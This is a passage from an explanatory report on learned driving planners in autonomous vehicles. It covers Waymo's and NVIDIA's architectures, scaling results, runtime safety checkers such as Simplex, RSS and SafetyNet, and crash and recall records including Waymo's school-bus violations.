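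The Waymo Foundation Model has two parts that interpret the scene and a third that decides what to do. The fast part, the sensor fusion encoder, combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. Dolgov gave the example of something appearing from behind a parked car, where "milliseconds really matter". The slow part, a vision-language model, handles scenes that need general knowledge. It is a network that processes both images and text, which Waymo trained using Gemini and then adapted to driving. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, the encoder may find nothing in the way, while the vision-language model can signal that the car should turn around or take another route.

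The third part, the world decoder, uses the output of the first two parts to predict what other road users will do, produce a detailed map, and generate the car's path. It also produces signals for a separate component that checks the path before the car follows it.

The encoder passes on a list of objects and road features that engineers can read, much as in older modular systems, and a set of embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning comes from training. Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who writes Understanding AI, suspects that the numbers for a pedestrian might capture the position of the head, arms and legs. This would let the decoder consider a pedestrian's wave, which a plain box leaves out. Engineers can still check that the encoder found the pedestrian, but they can't read everything the decoder uses, so a correct list of objects doesn't fully explain a path.

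The full models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo uses them as "teachers" and trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour, a method called distillation. Training also includes reinforcement learning in simulation.

Waymo used to rely on recordings of people driving, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds its human-driven mileage. Its Critic finds poor decisions in the driverless recordings, and Waymo generates better alternatives for the next version to learn from. This helps address the problem Ross and Bagnell identified in a practical way, because the recordings contain the situations that the car's own decisions lead to. However, mistakes that the Critic misses stay uncorrected, and only a company that already runs driverless cars can collect data this way.

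### What more data and computing buy

Developers also expected learned planners to keep getting better as they added data and computing power, whereas hand-coded planners improve mainly when engineers think of changes to make. The most careful published evidence on this comes from Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, about 300 times as much as ChauffeurNet had learned from. They trained 84 networks of different sizes to predict the movements of several road users at once, including the Waymo car.

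The prediction error fell smoothly as they used more computing. A simple formula fits the results:

$$L(C) = a\,C^{\,b} + L_{\infty}$$

Here *C* is the amount of computing used in training, *L* is the error, *b* is a negative number that sets how fast the error falls, and *L*<sub>∞</sub> is the error that would remain even with unlimited computing. Baniodeh and colleagues also found that the best way to use ten times the computing is to make the network about 4.3 times as large and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same amount of computing, the best driving network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, which suggests that driving needs a lot of data for the size of the network. Both findings help companies with large fleets, and small networks are also easier to run in a car.

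A lower prediction error doesn't guarantee better driving, as PDM-Open had shown. Baniodeh and colleagues therefore adapted the networks to follow a route and tested them in 30-second closed-loop simulations. At each step a network sampled 128 possible paths, and the software picked one that was typical of the set, with an adjustment for progress. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. Failures fell along a similar curve as the computing used for training increased.

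Baniodeh and colleagues found that forecasting and driving improved together as they made a single design larger. This seems to contradict the results of Dauner and colleagues, but Dauner's group compared planners with different designs and inputs.

The floor, meaning the number of failures that no amount of computing would fix, matters for safety. Suppose a planner fails in 100 test runs, the floor is 20, and each tenfold increase in computing halves the rest. Failures would fall from 100 to 60, then 40, then 30. The real curve showed signs of flattening, and Baniodeh and colleagues couldn't tell whether this came from the unpredictability of traffic, from reusing the same data, or from information lost between perception and the planner. The last explanation would support Tesla's complaint about interfaces. The measure also counts overly timid driving and a collision equally as failures,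 so it can't show how fast the dangerous failures declined.

These networks worked from a scene description that a separate perception system had produced. The results are therefore good evidence for learned planners, but not evidence that a single network does better than a modular system.

### NVIDIA, China and the hybrids

By 2026 most developers combined a learned planner with more conventional methods. At a Japanese industry summit in September, a partner at the consultancy PwC described this hybrid approach as the mainstream of development and said that rules set safety limits while a learned model assessed the situation (Nikkei Business, *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート*, 2026).

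NVIDIA presented one at the same event. Its Alpamayo 2 Super model has 34 billion parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts, and NVIDIA distils it into a model with about two billion for use in a car. The smaller model runs beside a "classical" system, and a separate layer chooses between their paths. Aurora, the driverless-truck company that Chris Urmson co-founded after leaving Google, also uses a learned planner to propose and rank paths within fixed rules. Mobileye has long paired its networks with published formulas for safe distances.

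Chinese developers have spread learned driving mainly through driver assistance. In China, cars costing about three million yen now come standard with systems that follow a route through city streets. Momenta, a supplier that works with 26 carmakers, collects data from such cars and uses the same technology in its driverless programme. Its newest model, R7, first learns from recordings how the physical world behaves. Xiaomi is still testing DriveRL on a small fleet.

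The table relies mostly on the companies' own descriptions, which say much more about the learned parts than about the hand-written ones.

| Developer | Learned parts | Hand-coded parts | Human supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woven Planet (2021) | The path, from a description of the scene | A small layer of rules that can correct the path | Safety driver |
| Tesla | Everything from camera images to steering and acceleration | Little that Tesla has described | Driver in customers' cars; some robotaxis have nobody in front |
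| Wayve | One model for the whole task | Unclear; its diagram includes a "safety expert" | Safety driver in its published road tests |
| Motional | Prediction, most candidate paths and their ranking | A conventional generator of extra paths | Aims at driverless operation; service paused in 2025 |
| Waymo | Perception, prediction and the path | Physical and legal limits in a partly learned checker | None in the car |
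| NVIDIA | One of two competing paths | Probably much of the "classical" system | Depends on the carmaker |
| Momenta | The driving model | Unpublished | Driver in mass-produced cars |

### The dispute over single-network systems

Nearly every developer in the table lets a learned model propose the path, so they now disagree about how much structure should surround it. In August 2026 Waymo published its ten lessons, in which Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, warned that pure end-to-end systems risk "black box failures" because engineers can't easily tell how they reach decisions. He told Axios that Waymo had tried the approach and that "just pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety ...". He added that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car has no refresh button. Axios named Tesla, Wayve and the truck developer Waabi as companies taking the approach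 he criticised.

According to Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, Waymo also attacked the business plan of developing driver assistance step by step into full self-driving, calling it a "false summit". This claim is separate from the one about architecture, because a company could build a single-network system for driverless use from the start, or improve a modular driver-assistance system until it needed no driver.

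Waymo has more driverless experience than any of the companies it criticised, which makes its judgement more credible. But it has not published its safety standard in a form that outsiders could apply, or the results of the tests that the single-network systems failed. As Axios pointed out, Waymo also benefits if regulators come to expect the sensors, maps and checks it already has. Its own researchers have sounded less certain. Anguelov said in March 2025 that a few large components work best, but that "there is no consensus yet if it should be one component".

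Tesla and Wayve appeal to the "Bitter Lesson", the observation that AI designs with built-in human knowledge have often done well at first but then fallen behind simpler ones that make better use of computing power. On this view, Waymo's readable objects and separate encoder help today but will get in the way later. The scaling results give this some support, but they also weaken it as an argument against Waymo, which also trains its whole model together and scales it up. Thirumalai himself condemns "modular spaghetti" and recommends letting data decide what matters in place of "brittle human priors", a position close to Elluswamy's.

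Lee had argued in December 2025 that both sides exaggerate the difference. He wrote that without its sensor fusion encoder, Waymo's model would look much like those at Tesla and Wayve. Waymo could remove the encoder if it added little, so the company is hardly stuck with an outdated design. Lee also noted that Wayve's diagram of its supposedly unified model includes a "safety expert sub-system", and that Wayve has written about an emergency reflex that could use extra sensors. He suspects that Tesla and Wayve play down such parts because investors like the story of a radically new approach, and he expects Wayve to need more of them as it gets closer to selling its system.

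All three companies now let a network choose the path, so Lee is right about the question that divided the industry for most of its history. His argument is weaker on assurance, because two systems can drive in much the same way and still differ in how much evidence their developers can show to others. Removing the encoder would also remove the list of objects that Waymo's engineers check, which Lee says lets them test one part of the system separately.

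Road results can't settle the dispute yet. Waymo's cars have lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla's rely on cameras, so a difference in safety between them wouldn't show which architecture was better. Tesla has also driven only a million miles without monitors, compared with Waymo's 200 million driverless miles. That is fewer than the 1.6 million crash-free miles needed just to show that a car matches the human rate of reported crashes. Tesla has also become more cautious in its plans for customers' cars. It now aims to let them drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, and only inside its robotaxi zones, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*.

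## Can a separate checker make a learned planner safe enough?

Most developers who let a neural network choose the car's path also add a runtime checker, a separate component that tests each proposed path while the car drives and can reject or replace it. The network can then be as complicated as its developers like, because the safety argument depends mainly on a checker simple enough for engineers to read and test thoroughly. Koopman and Wagner (2016) suggested this kind of split for self-driving cars in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*. They thought certifying the complex driving algorithms was still a major challenge, but that it was "within reach" to design the car so that existing software-safety methods would be enough.

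### The Simplex architecture

The idea is older than today's learned planners. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set it out in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", according to a thesis by Crenshaw (2008). Sha's Simplex architecture pairs a high-performance controller that nobody can verify with a simple, verified one that takes over when the system gets close to danger.

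*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting problem. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that is too complex to verify, and a slow one that they have proved correct. They run the fast program first, but allow it only to rearrange the items. A checker then goes through the list once to confirm that it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The output is always correct, even if a different program or a person does the first sort.

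Driving is harder, because no quick test can establish that a steering command is correct. Sha therefore checks only whether the simple backup controller could still recover after the command. Suppose a car is moving at 10 metres per second and the backup needs 9.25 metres to stop it. The planner issues ten commands a second, so the car moves one metre between them. If a person is standing 12 metres ahead, the checker lets the planner continue, because the car will still have 11 metres to stop after the next command. At 10 metres the backup has to brake, because one more command would leave only nine.

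The Boeing 777 works in a similar way. Its normal flight-control software is new and complex, while its backup uses control laws that had been used on the 747 for more than 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft in conditions that the backup can handle.

A separate checker is attractive to anyone who retrains a network every few weeks, because a checker that fully enforces a requirement keeps enforcing it after the planner changes, just as Sha's sorting system stays correct whatever the fast program is. Developers would not have to collect millions of miles of new evidence for that requirement. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating "capability" from "authority". The network supplies the skill but keeps control only while a monitor permits it.

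### Dividing an integrity requirement

A rule in ISO 26262 suits designs with a separate checker because it lets engineers divide a requirement between two components and give each a lower integrity level than the original. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, gives the two conditions: each component must be able to satisfy the requirement by itself, and the two must be sufficiently independent.

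The standard allows a requirement at ASIL D, its most demanding level, to be split between two components in three ways: C and A, B and B, or D and ordinary quality management. With the last split, nobody would have to trace a requirement such as yielding at a crossing through a learned planner's network, but the checker alone would have to meet that requirement to ASIL D. A split into B and B would demand less of the checker, but engineers would have to show that a neural network meets ASIL B, which brings back most of the difficulties that Salay and Czarnecki found.

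Independence is also hard to achieve. Schildbach notes that separate teams writing the same software tend to make the same mistakes, so a second planner of the same kind adds little. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) accordingly says the rule relies on diversity as well as redundancy. If both components run on one computer, engineers also have to stop the planner from overwriting the checker's memory or using up its processing time. Sha listed much the same conditions for Simplex.

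The standard already recommends many of the tools a separate checker could use. Salay and Czarnecki reviewed its mechanisms for detecting software errors, including range checks, plausibility checks and external monitoring, and judged that in general they work equally well for learned components.

Schildbach notes that ISO 26262 was mainly for functions that are safe once they switch off. If cruise control fails, for example, it can shut down and leave the driver in charge. But a driverless car on a motorway has nobody to take over, so if the checker rejects the planner's path, something else has to steer and brake.

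### A formula for a safe distance

A checker also needs an exact rule for what counts as dangerous. The best-known rules are Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), introduced in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). RSS is meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash, as long as other drivers stay within reasonable limits. It doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't escape if a neighbouring car swerves into it.

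For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

$$d_{min} = v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2\,b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_f}$$

Here *v<sub>r</sub>* and *v<sub>f</sub>* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes at *b<sub>f</sub>*, the hardest braking the model allows. Meanwhile, the rear car accelerates at *a* until it responds, then brakes at only *b<sub>r</sub>*, its guaranteed minimum. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

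Suppose both cars are doing 25 m/s (56 mph), the response takes 0.5 seconds, the rear car can accelerate at 3 m/s², and the braking rates are 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front one. Then

$$d_{min} = 12.5 + 0.4 + 87.8 - 39.1 \approx 62 \text{ metres}$$

The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions goes step by step through time. While the gap is at least *d<sub>min</sub>*, the rear car can drive in any way its acceleration limit allows. When the gap falls below *d<sub>min</sub>*, the car still has just enough room to respond and stop, and RSS requires it to brake until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. No collision can happen in that interval, and the same argument covers the next one. With several cars nearby, the software calculates a limit for each and applies the strictest, which keeps the amount of computation small.

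None of this depends on how the planner works, which is why RSS suits a checker. It does depend heavily on the chosen numbers:

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 62 m |
| Rear car promises to brake at 6 m/s² | 32 m |
| Front car never brakes harder than 6 m/s² | 49 m |
| Front car could stop instantly | 101 m |

The 49-metre gap is more practical in traffic, but the proof fails if the front car brakes at 8 m/s². In the worst case the rear car then hits it at about 10 m/s. The 101-metre gap is safe against any braking, but other drivers would keep merging into it, and the rear car would have to drop back each time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this conflict between soundness and usefulness, and argue that regulators should set the numbers.

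The same conflict affects the left turn into a queue. At 9 m/s (20 mph), the formula gives about 13.6 metres. If the checker enforced that distance both ahead of and behind a five-metre car, the car would need a gap of about 32 metres, more than the 25 metres that Boss's hand-written rule required in 2007. A developer who chose a learned planner because it merges like a person could find that the checker rejects those merges.

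### SafetyNet

SafetyNet, the planner that Vitelli and colleagues built at Woven Planet, is a rare case in which researchers published results with and without the checker. They trained the network on 300 hours of expert driving in San Francisco and Palo Alto and kept another 80 hours for testing. A rule-based "fallback layer" then tested each path the network proposed in three ways:

- Physical feasibility: acceleration, jerk, curvature and steering had to stay within limits that came from vehicle tests.
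- Legality: the path couldn't run a red light or stop sign, violate the right of way or leave the drivable surface.
- Collision risk: the path couldn't overlap the predicted positions of other road users, follow too closely, or leave too little time before a collision.

If the path passed, the car followed it. If it failed, the layer generated simpler paths along the lane, some keeping a steady speed, some keeping a distance from the car in front, and some making an emergency stop. It ran the same tests on these and, from those that passed, chose the one closest to the network's original path.

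Vitelli and colleagues compared the two versions in closed-loop simulation, where other vehicles could brake for the car but otherwise followed their recorded routes.

| Events per 1,000 miles | Network alone | With fallback layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 |
| Driving much more slowly than the human did | 213.9 | 277.0 |
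| Leaving the route | 0 | 0 |

Collisions fell by 95 per cent, and they stayed close to zero even when the team used poor networks trained on less than 50 hours of driving. That supports Sha's claim that safety can rest on the simple component. The network errors that the layer caught included cutting corners, sometimes driving as though a bus were the size of a car, and occasionally failing to yield to oncoming vehicles near traffic lights. The team traced this last error to the artificial disturbances it had added to the training data.

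The layer also increased overly slow driving by 30 per cent, which Vitelli and colleagues call a necessary trade-off. There were still 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, or one every 217 miles. The count includes coming within five centimetres of a kerb or obstacle, so not all of these would have been crashes, but no company could run a driverless service at that rate. In one failure, the network had brought the car close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The layer had no rule about how close to the line the car could drive, and by the time it reacted, its alternative path couldn't keep a comfortable distance.

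SafetyNet drove more than 150 miles in central San Francisco with safety drivers, merging, yielding to pedestrians and going round parked cars. This is too little driving to say much about safety, since a car with the collision rate measured in simulation would have about an even chance of covering 150 miles without a collision. The fallback layer's share of the driving, 7.9 per cent of the time, is more informative. It makes the layer a small hand-coded planner rather than just an emergency brake, and its engineers have to make it good enough for city traffic.

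### What Waymo and NVIDIA use

Waymo added what it calls an independent validation layer to its cars. In its August 2026 account, Waymo says this separate system checks every proposed path against "hard physics-based constraints" and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. These checks resemble SafetyNet's layer, but Waymo also calls the system "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI.

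Learning is useful in a checker because a fixed formula can't tell whether a pedestrian at the kerb is about to step out, and a checker that treated every pedestrian as a threat would stop the car on every busy street. But the learned parts of the checker are as hard to verify as a learned planner. Sha's argument depends on a simple, verified component, and Waymo hasn't published enough to show how much of its layer is simple and verified. A layer that uses a network to estimate the danger and a fixed rule to make the final decision would be much easier to assess than one that uses a network for both.

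The layer may also not be fully independent, because some of its signals come from the model that generates the path. Waymo says this model's list of objects also helps with safety checks while the car drives. If the model misses an object, the layer could miss it too, unless it has another source of information, such as its own access to the lidar.

NVIDIA runs a complete conventional driving system beside the learned one, and says it has its own "safety-certified" perception and planning. This design comes closer to the independence ISO 26262 requires than a checker that depends on the planner's perception would.

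NVIDIA representatives have described the choice between the two systems slightly differently. Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, said in January 2026 that when the evaluator isn't very confident, "we go back to a simpler, safer guardrail system", as quoted by TechInformed (2026). In September, NVIDIA's Matt Cragun described a layer that evaluates the paths from both systems in real time and selects one, according to Nikkei Business. The difference matters for safety because a switch that relies on the network's own confidence fails when the network is confident and wrong, while one that tests the path itself can still catch the mistake. Even then, both paths can be unsafe, so a layer that only picks the better one can still select an unsafe path.

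### Errors that planner and checker share

A checker is only worth its full value if it fails in different situations from the planner. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous path once every *N* miles. A share *s* of those paths comes from perception errors that also mislead the checker, and the checker misses a share *m* of the rest. The rate at which dangerous paths get through is

$$\text{rate} = \frac{1}{N}\,\big[\,s + (1-s)\,m\,\big]$$

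Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous path once every 10,000 miles (*N*) and the checker misses one in a thousand of them (*m*). If the checker's errors are fully independent of the planner's, it lets through one dangerous path every 10 million miles. If just 1 per cent of the dangerous paths come from perception errors that the planner and checker share, it lets one through every 910,000 miles. Improving the checker's rules would then hardly help, since about nine in ten of the remaining failures come from perception.

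SafetyNet's network and its fallback layer both used the output of the car's ordinary perception system. The simulated scenes were also made from recorded perception output, so a pedestrian that the system had missed would have been absent from the network's input, the layer's checks and the collision count. The 95 per cent reduction therefore measures how well the layer corrected bad planning, assuming perception was correct. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a newer guard with a similar dependence. It can attach to any trained driving network without retraining, but only if the network exposes its "scene signals".

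Mobileye responds by giving the car separate sensing systems that can each detect an object alone. If each misses something dangerous in one hour out of 31,600, and their errors are unrelated, both will miss it in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Testing each system separately would take roughly 100,000 hours, which a company can manage. This calculation depends on the errors being unrelated, but heavy rain can degrade cameras and lidar together, and a few such conditions would make simultaneous failures far more common than once in a billion hours.

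### When no safe path is left

Rejecting a path helps only if there is a better one. *Mosaic* (2026) describes a system that first considers paths from a learned planner and from PDM-Closed, the hand-coded planner that had led the nuPlan benchmark. If neither path passes verification, the car makes an emergency stop, which doesn't have to pass because the system has no other option left.

Stopping is often the right choice at low speed in a city, but it can cause a rear-end crash on a motorway and could be fatal on a level crossing. Pulling over can be dangerous too, as the Cruise crash in San Francisco showed.

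False alarms make this worse. A checker that tests ten paths a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If it wrongly rejects one safe path in a million, the car brakes for no reason about once every 28 hours of driving, and a fleet of 1,000 cars does so about 36 times an hour. Uber added its one-second braking delay because of this risk. Loosening a checker to avoid false alarms also lets more real dangers through.

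### Hazards outside the rules

A checker covers only the hazards that somebody wrote down. In Waymo's example of a burning vehicle beside a clear lane, a path along that lane would pass all of SafetyNet's tests because it is smooth, legal and free of obstacles. Current checkers also concentrate on the next few seconds. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that they mostly check for collisions, leaving the road and similar local problems, and proposes also checking whether a command leaves the car able to finish its journey and keep out of restricted areas.

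Engineers can add rules for each new hazard, but with enough rules they are once again maintaining a hand-coded planner, with the interactions between rules that developers wanted to escape. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a set of technical notes on safety arguments, lists the feasibility of the monitor as a design challenge for this or a similar reason.

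Supporters fairly reply that a checker can be useful without recognising every hazard. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* says that a monitor limits how much of a system engineers need to trust highly. A rule such as "never enter a junction on red" is worth enforcing even though it does nothing about burning vehicles, and developers can focus their tests of the planner on what the rules don't cover. A checker can also help the car reach its destination by preventing crashes. In experiments with the newer guard, which replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one, task success rose by 15 per cent.

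### Checkers with a proof

Some researchers go further and prove that the checker is correct. *Safe AI for CPS* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) describes a method for networks trained by reinforcement learning. Engineers write equations for the car's motion and use a computer to prove that, under those equations, certain actions can never lead to a collision. Software then turns the proof into a monitor, and the network may choose only actions that the monitor allows.

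For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the monitor permits acceleration only if

$$\text{gap} > vT + \tfrac{1}{2}(A+D)\,T^2 + \frac{\big(v + (A+D)\,T\big)^2}{2\,(B-D)}$$

Here *v* is the car's speed, *T* the time until the next decision, *A* its acceleration, *B* its braking and *D* the largest error in how the car carries out a command. At 10 m/s, with *T* at 0.1 seconds, *A* at 2 m/s², *B* at 6 m/s² and *D* at 1 m/s², the gap must exceed 11.6 metres. The proof covers every error up to *D*, including unlikely ones, because an error with a 5 per cent chance will probably occur at some point in a long drive.

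Strauss and Mitsch (2023) did the same for RSS in *Slow Down, Move Over*. They proved by computer that its following distances prevent collisions between two cars in one lane, whether travelling in the same direction or towards each other. They then derived working controllers and monitors from the proof. This removes one worry about hand-written checkers, that the programmer might have got the formula or the code wrong.

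The proof holds only while the equations describe the real car. On ice, braking might drop from 6 m/s² to 2, and the distance needed to stop from 10 m/s would grow from about 8 metres to 25. Fulton and Platzer use a second monitor that compares the car's actual motion with the equations, but it would detect the mismatch only after the car had begun to slide, and the car would still need about 17 more metres to stop. Their method then lets the network choose any action, and training rewards it for returning to conditions the equations cover.

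The equations also take the obstacle's position as given. Fulton and Platzer called it an open problem even to specify what correct perception would mean. One way round this is to prove something much smaller. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, a group that includes Sha, build on an earlier design whose safety layer has its own lidar detector, with no machine learning in it. The detector doesn't identify objects. It is guaranteed only to find any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance:

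$$\text{height} \ge k \times \text{distance} + b$$

The constants *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If *k* were 0.01 and *b* were 0.2 metres, the detector would be certain to find anything half a metre tall at 30 metres. Engineers can then work out the highest speed from which the car can stop within the guaranteed range.

A layer like this might have saved the pedestrian in Tempe, because its detector doesn't use the labels that Uber's software kept changing. When the software first placed her partly in the car's lane, 1.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 29 metres away. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², it would have needed about 29 metres to stop, so it would have stopped just short of her or hit her at low speed. The layer might not have helped the woman in San Francisco, because somebody lying on the road may be too low for the guarantee to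 cover.

The earlier design could respond only by bringing the car to a full stop, and it could slow the car considerably even when the learned system was working properly. In the 2026 version, the safety layer first sends the planner the constraint it broke so that it can produce another path. The layer stops the car only if the new path also fails. The group proved that the chosen action is always safe under three assumptions: the checker never approves an unsafe action, the car starts with a safe action available and every safe action leads to another, and the layer is operating within its stated limits. The second assumption is the hardest to guarantee in traffic, because another driver can take away the last safe action by pulling in front of the car.

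## What do recalls and crash records show about cars with learned planners?

Cars with learned planners have now driven far enough on public roads to have a record of crashes, recalls and traffic violations. The record includes situations that nobody thought to put in a simulator or a proof. But Waymo's and Tesla's cars differ in their sensors, maps, roads and human supervision as well as in their planners, so a difference between their records may not come from the planners.

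A fair test would run a hand-coded and a learned planner in otherwise identical cars on the same streets. Waymo could approximate this by comparing its crash rates before and after it changed planners, but it hasn't said when it made the change.

Recall filings could help, because the form manufacturers send to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, has a space for the cause of the defect. Waymo left that space blank in its filings on school buses and freeway construction zones, although it described both faults elsewhere on the form. NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the construction-zone recall and listed the faulty component as self-driving software, a category that covers perception, prediction, the planner and any runtime checker.

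### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo says its cars are involved in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure from September 2026 that Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, repeats. Such a figure comes from comparing two rates:

$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{Waymo crashes} \,/\, \text{Waymo miles}}{\text{human crashes} \,/\, \text{human miles}}$$

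Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues explained how they compare the company's crash rates with human drivers' in a 2025 paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires under its Standing General Order, and the mileage from the company. For the human rate, they used crash records for similar vehicles and roads in the places where Waymo operates. They separately counted crashes with any reported injury, crashes in which an airbag opened, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death.

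The largest reduction was in crashes with other vehicles at intersections. Waymo had 96 per cent fewer of these crashes with a reported injury than the human benchmark (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99) and 91 per cent fewer with an airbag deployment (76 to 98). Waymo was not significantly worse than the benchmark in any of the 11 crash types studied.

Estimates for serious crashes are less certain because there are so few of them. If human drivers would have had 13 serious crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars had two, that would be 85 per cent fewer, but the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 44 to 98 per cent. Over four times the distance, with eight crashes against 52, the range would narrow to about 70 to 93 per cent. Deaths are rarer still. Even with no deaths, it would take roughly 270 million miles to show that Waymo's cars match the human death rate,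 and they have driven 200 million without a driver.

These comparisons may favour Waymo for reasons other than how its cars drive. A Waymo on its way to pick somebody up has no one inside to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least one person aboard. The airbag figures avoid most of that problem and still favour Waymo. Its cars are also newer than the average car. To account for this, a 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, which covered liability claims over 25.3 million miles, also compared Waymo with recent human-driven models only. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90 per cent fewer than the recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

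A harder problem is that Waymo's staff wrote the 2025 paper and Waymo took part in the insurer's study. Outsiders can look up the crash reports, but they depend on the company for the number of miles driven. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complained that the Standing General Order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far they drive (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). The letter also cites a January 2026 Bloomberg article by David Zipper, "We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers".

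Even so, the evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets is strong. The reductions are large and appear in several outcomes, and an insurer's claims data support this finding. The evidence is weaker for freeways, because the 2025 paper covers driving up to January of that year and Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

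It is much less clear how much the learned planner contributed to Waymo's lower crash rates. A driverless car can't have a drunk or tired driver, and Waymo's lidar works in the dark, whatever kind of planner the car uses. Waymo had also reported large reductions in injury crashes by December 2023, ten months before it said that a new family of models was improving its driving plans. The crash rates are therefore good evidence that a company can use a learned planner in a safe car, but they don't establish that the learned planner made the car safer than a hand-coded one would have.

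Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that happens not to cause a crash. They would hardly reflect Waymo's two most persistent faults, which involve school buses and closed freeway lanes.

### School buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving around one. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month, and the Austin school district told the agency it had documented 19 illegal passes by Waymos (Michigan Public, 2025).

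Waymo gives its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December. The software includes features meant to keep the car from holding up "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. These features had caused no known problem of this kind until Waymo released software on 20 August that predicted other road users' intentions differently. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

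The trouble therefore began with a change to prediction, but the wrong decision came from a feature that Waymo had not reported changing. Critics of hand-coded planners complain about this kind of interaction, in which improving one part makes another go wrong. Waymo hasn't said whether the feature was a written rule or something a network had learned. It says that, since the fix, the software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying still for the bus. Engineers could make that change by reordering two rules, changing a weight in a cost function, or retraining a network with a different reward.

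Waymo fixed the fault within eight weeks of the first known incident, on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. Engineers identified the cause in October, and on 30 October the company decided to send out a fix before its next regular release. The fix reached all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, the last of them on 14 November, when some cars may not yet have had the new software. It reported no collisions. The 12 citations can't be compared directly with Austin's 19 passes, because a car can pass a bus without getting a ticket and some of the passes may have had another cause.

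A year later, on 9 November, *NHTSA Investigates If Waymo Robotaxis Are Still Running School Bus Stop Signs* (Chen, 2026) reported that NHTSA had opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 recall had worked. It covers nearly 3,000 cars, and most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

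That could happen even if the fix largely worked, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose the fault caused ten violations a month for two months, and the fix cut the rate by three-quarters, to 2.5 a month. There would be 20 violations before the fix and 22 or 23 over the next nine school months. A growing fleet would raise the later number further. To find out how well the fix worked, NHTSA needs the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, before and after.

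A lower rate may not be enough, however. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, which suggests it considered the average human a relevant standard. But the law requires a driver to stop for every bus. Koopman's objection to averages applies here, since stopping for other buses does not protect a child crossing in front of one that the car passes.

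Waymo says its validation layer checks every proposed path against traffic laws, but it hasn't published what the layer did during these violations. The layer may have had no rule for school buses, or it may have received wrong information about the bus's lights and stop arm. The filings don't connect the violations to a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are investigating that crash separately.

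### Closed freeway lanes

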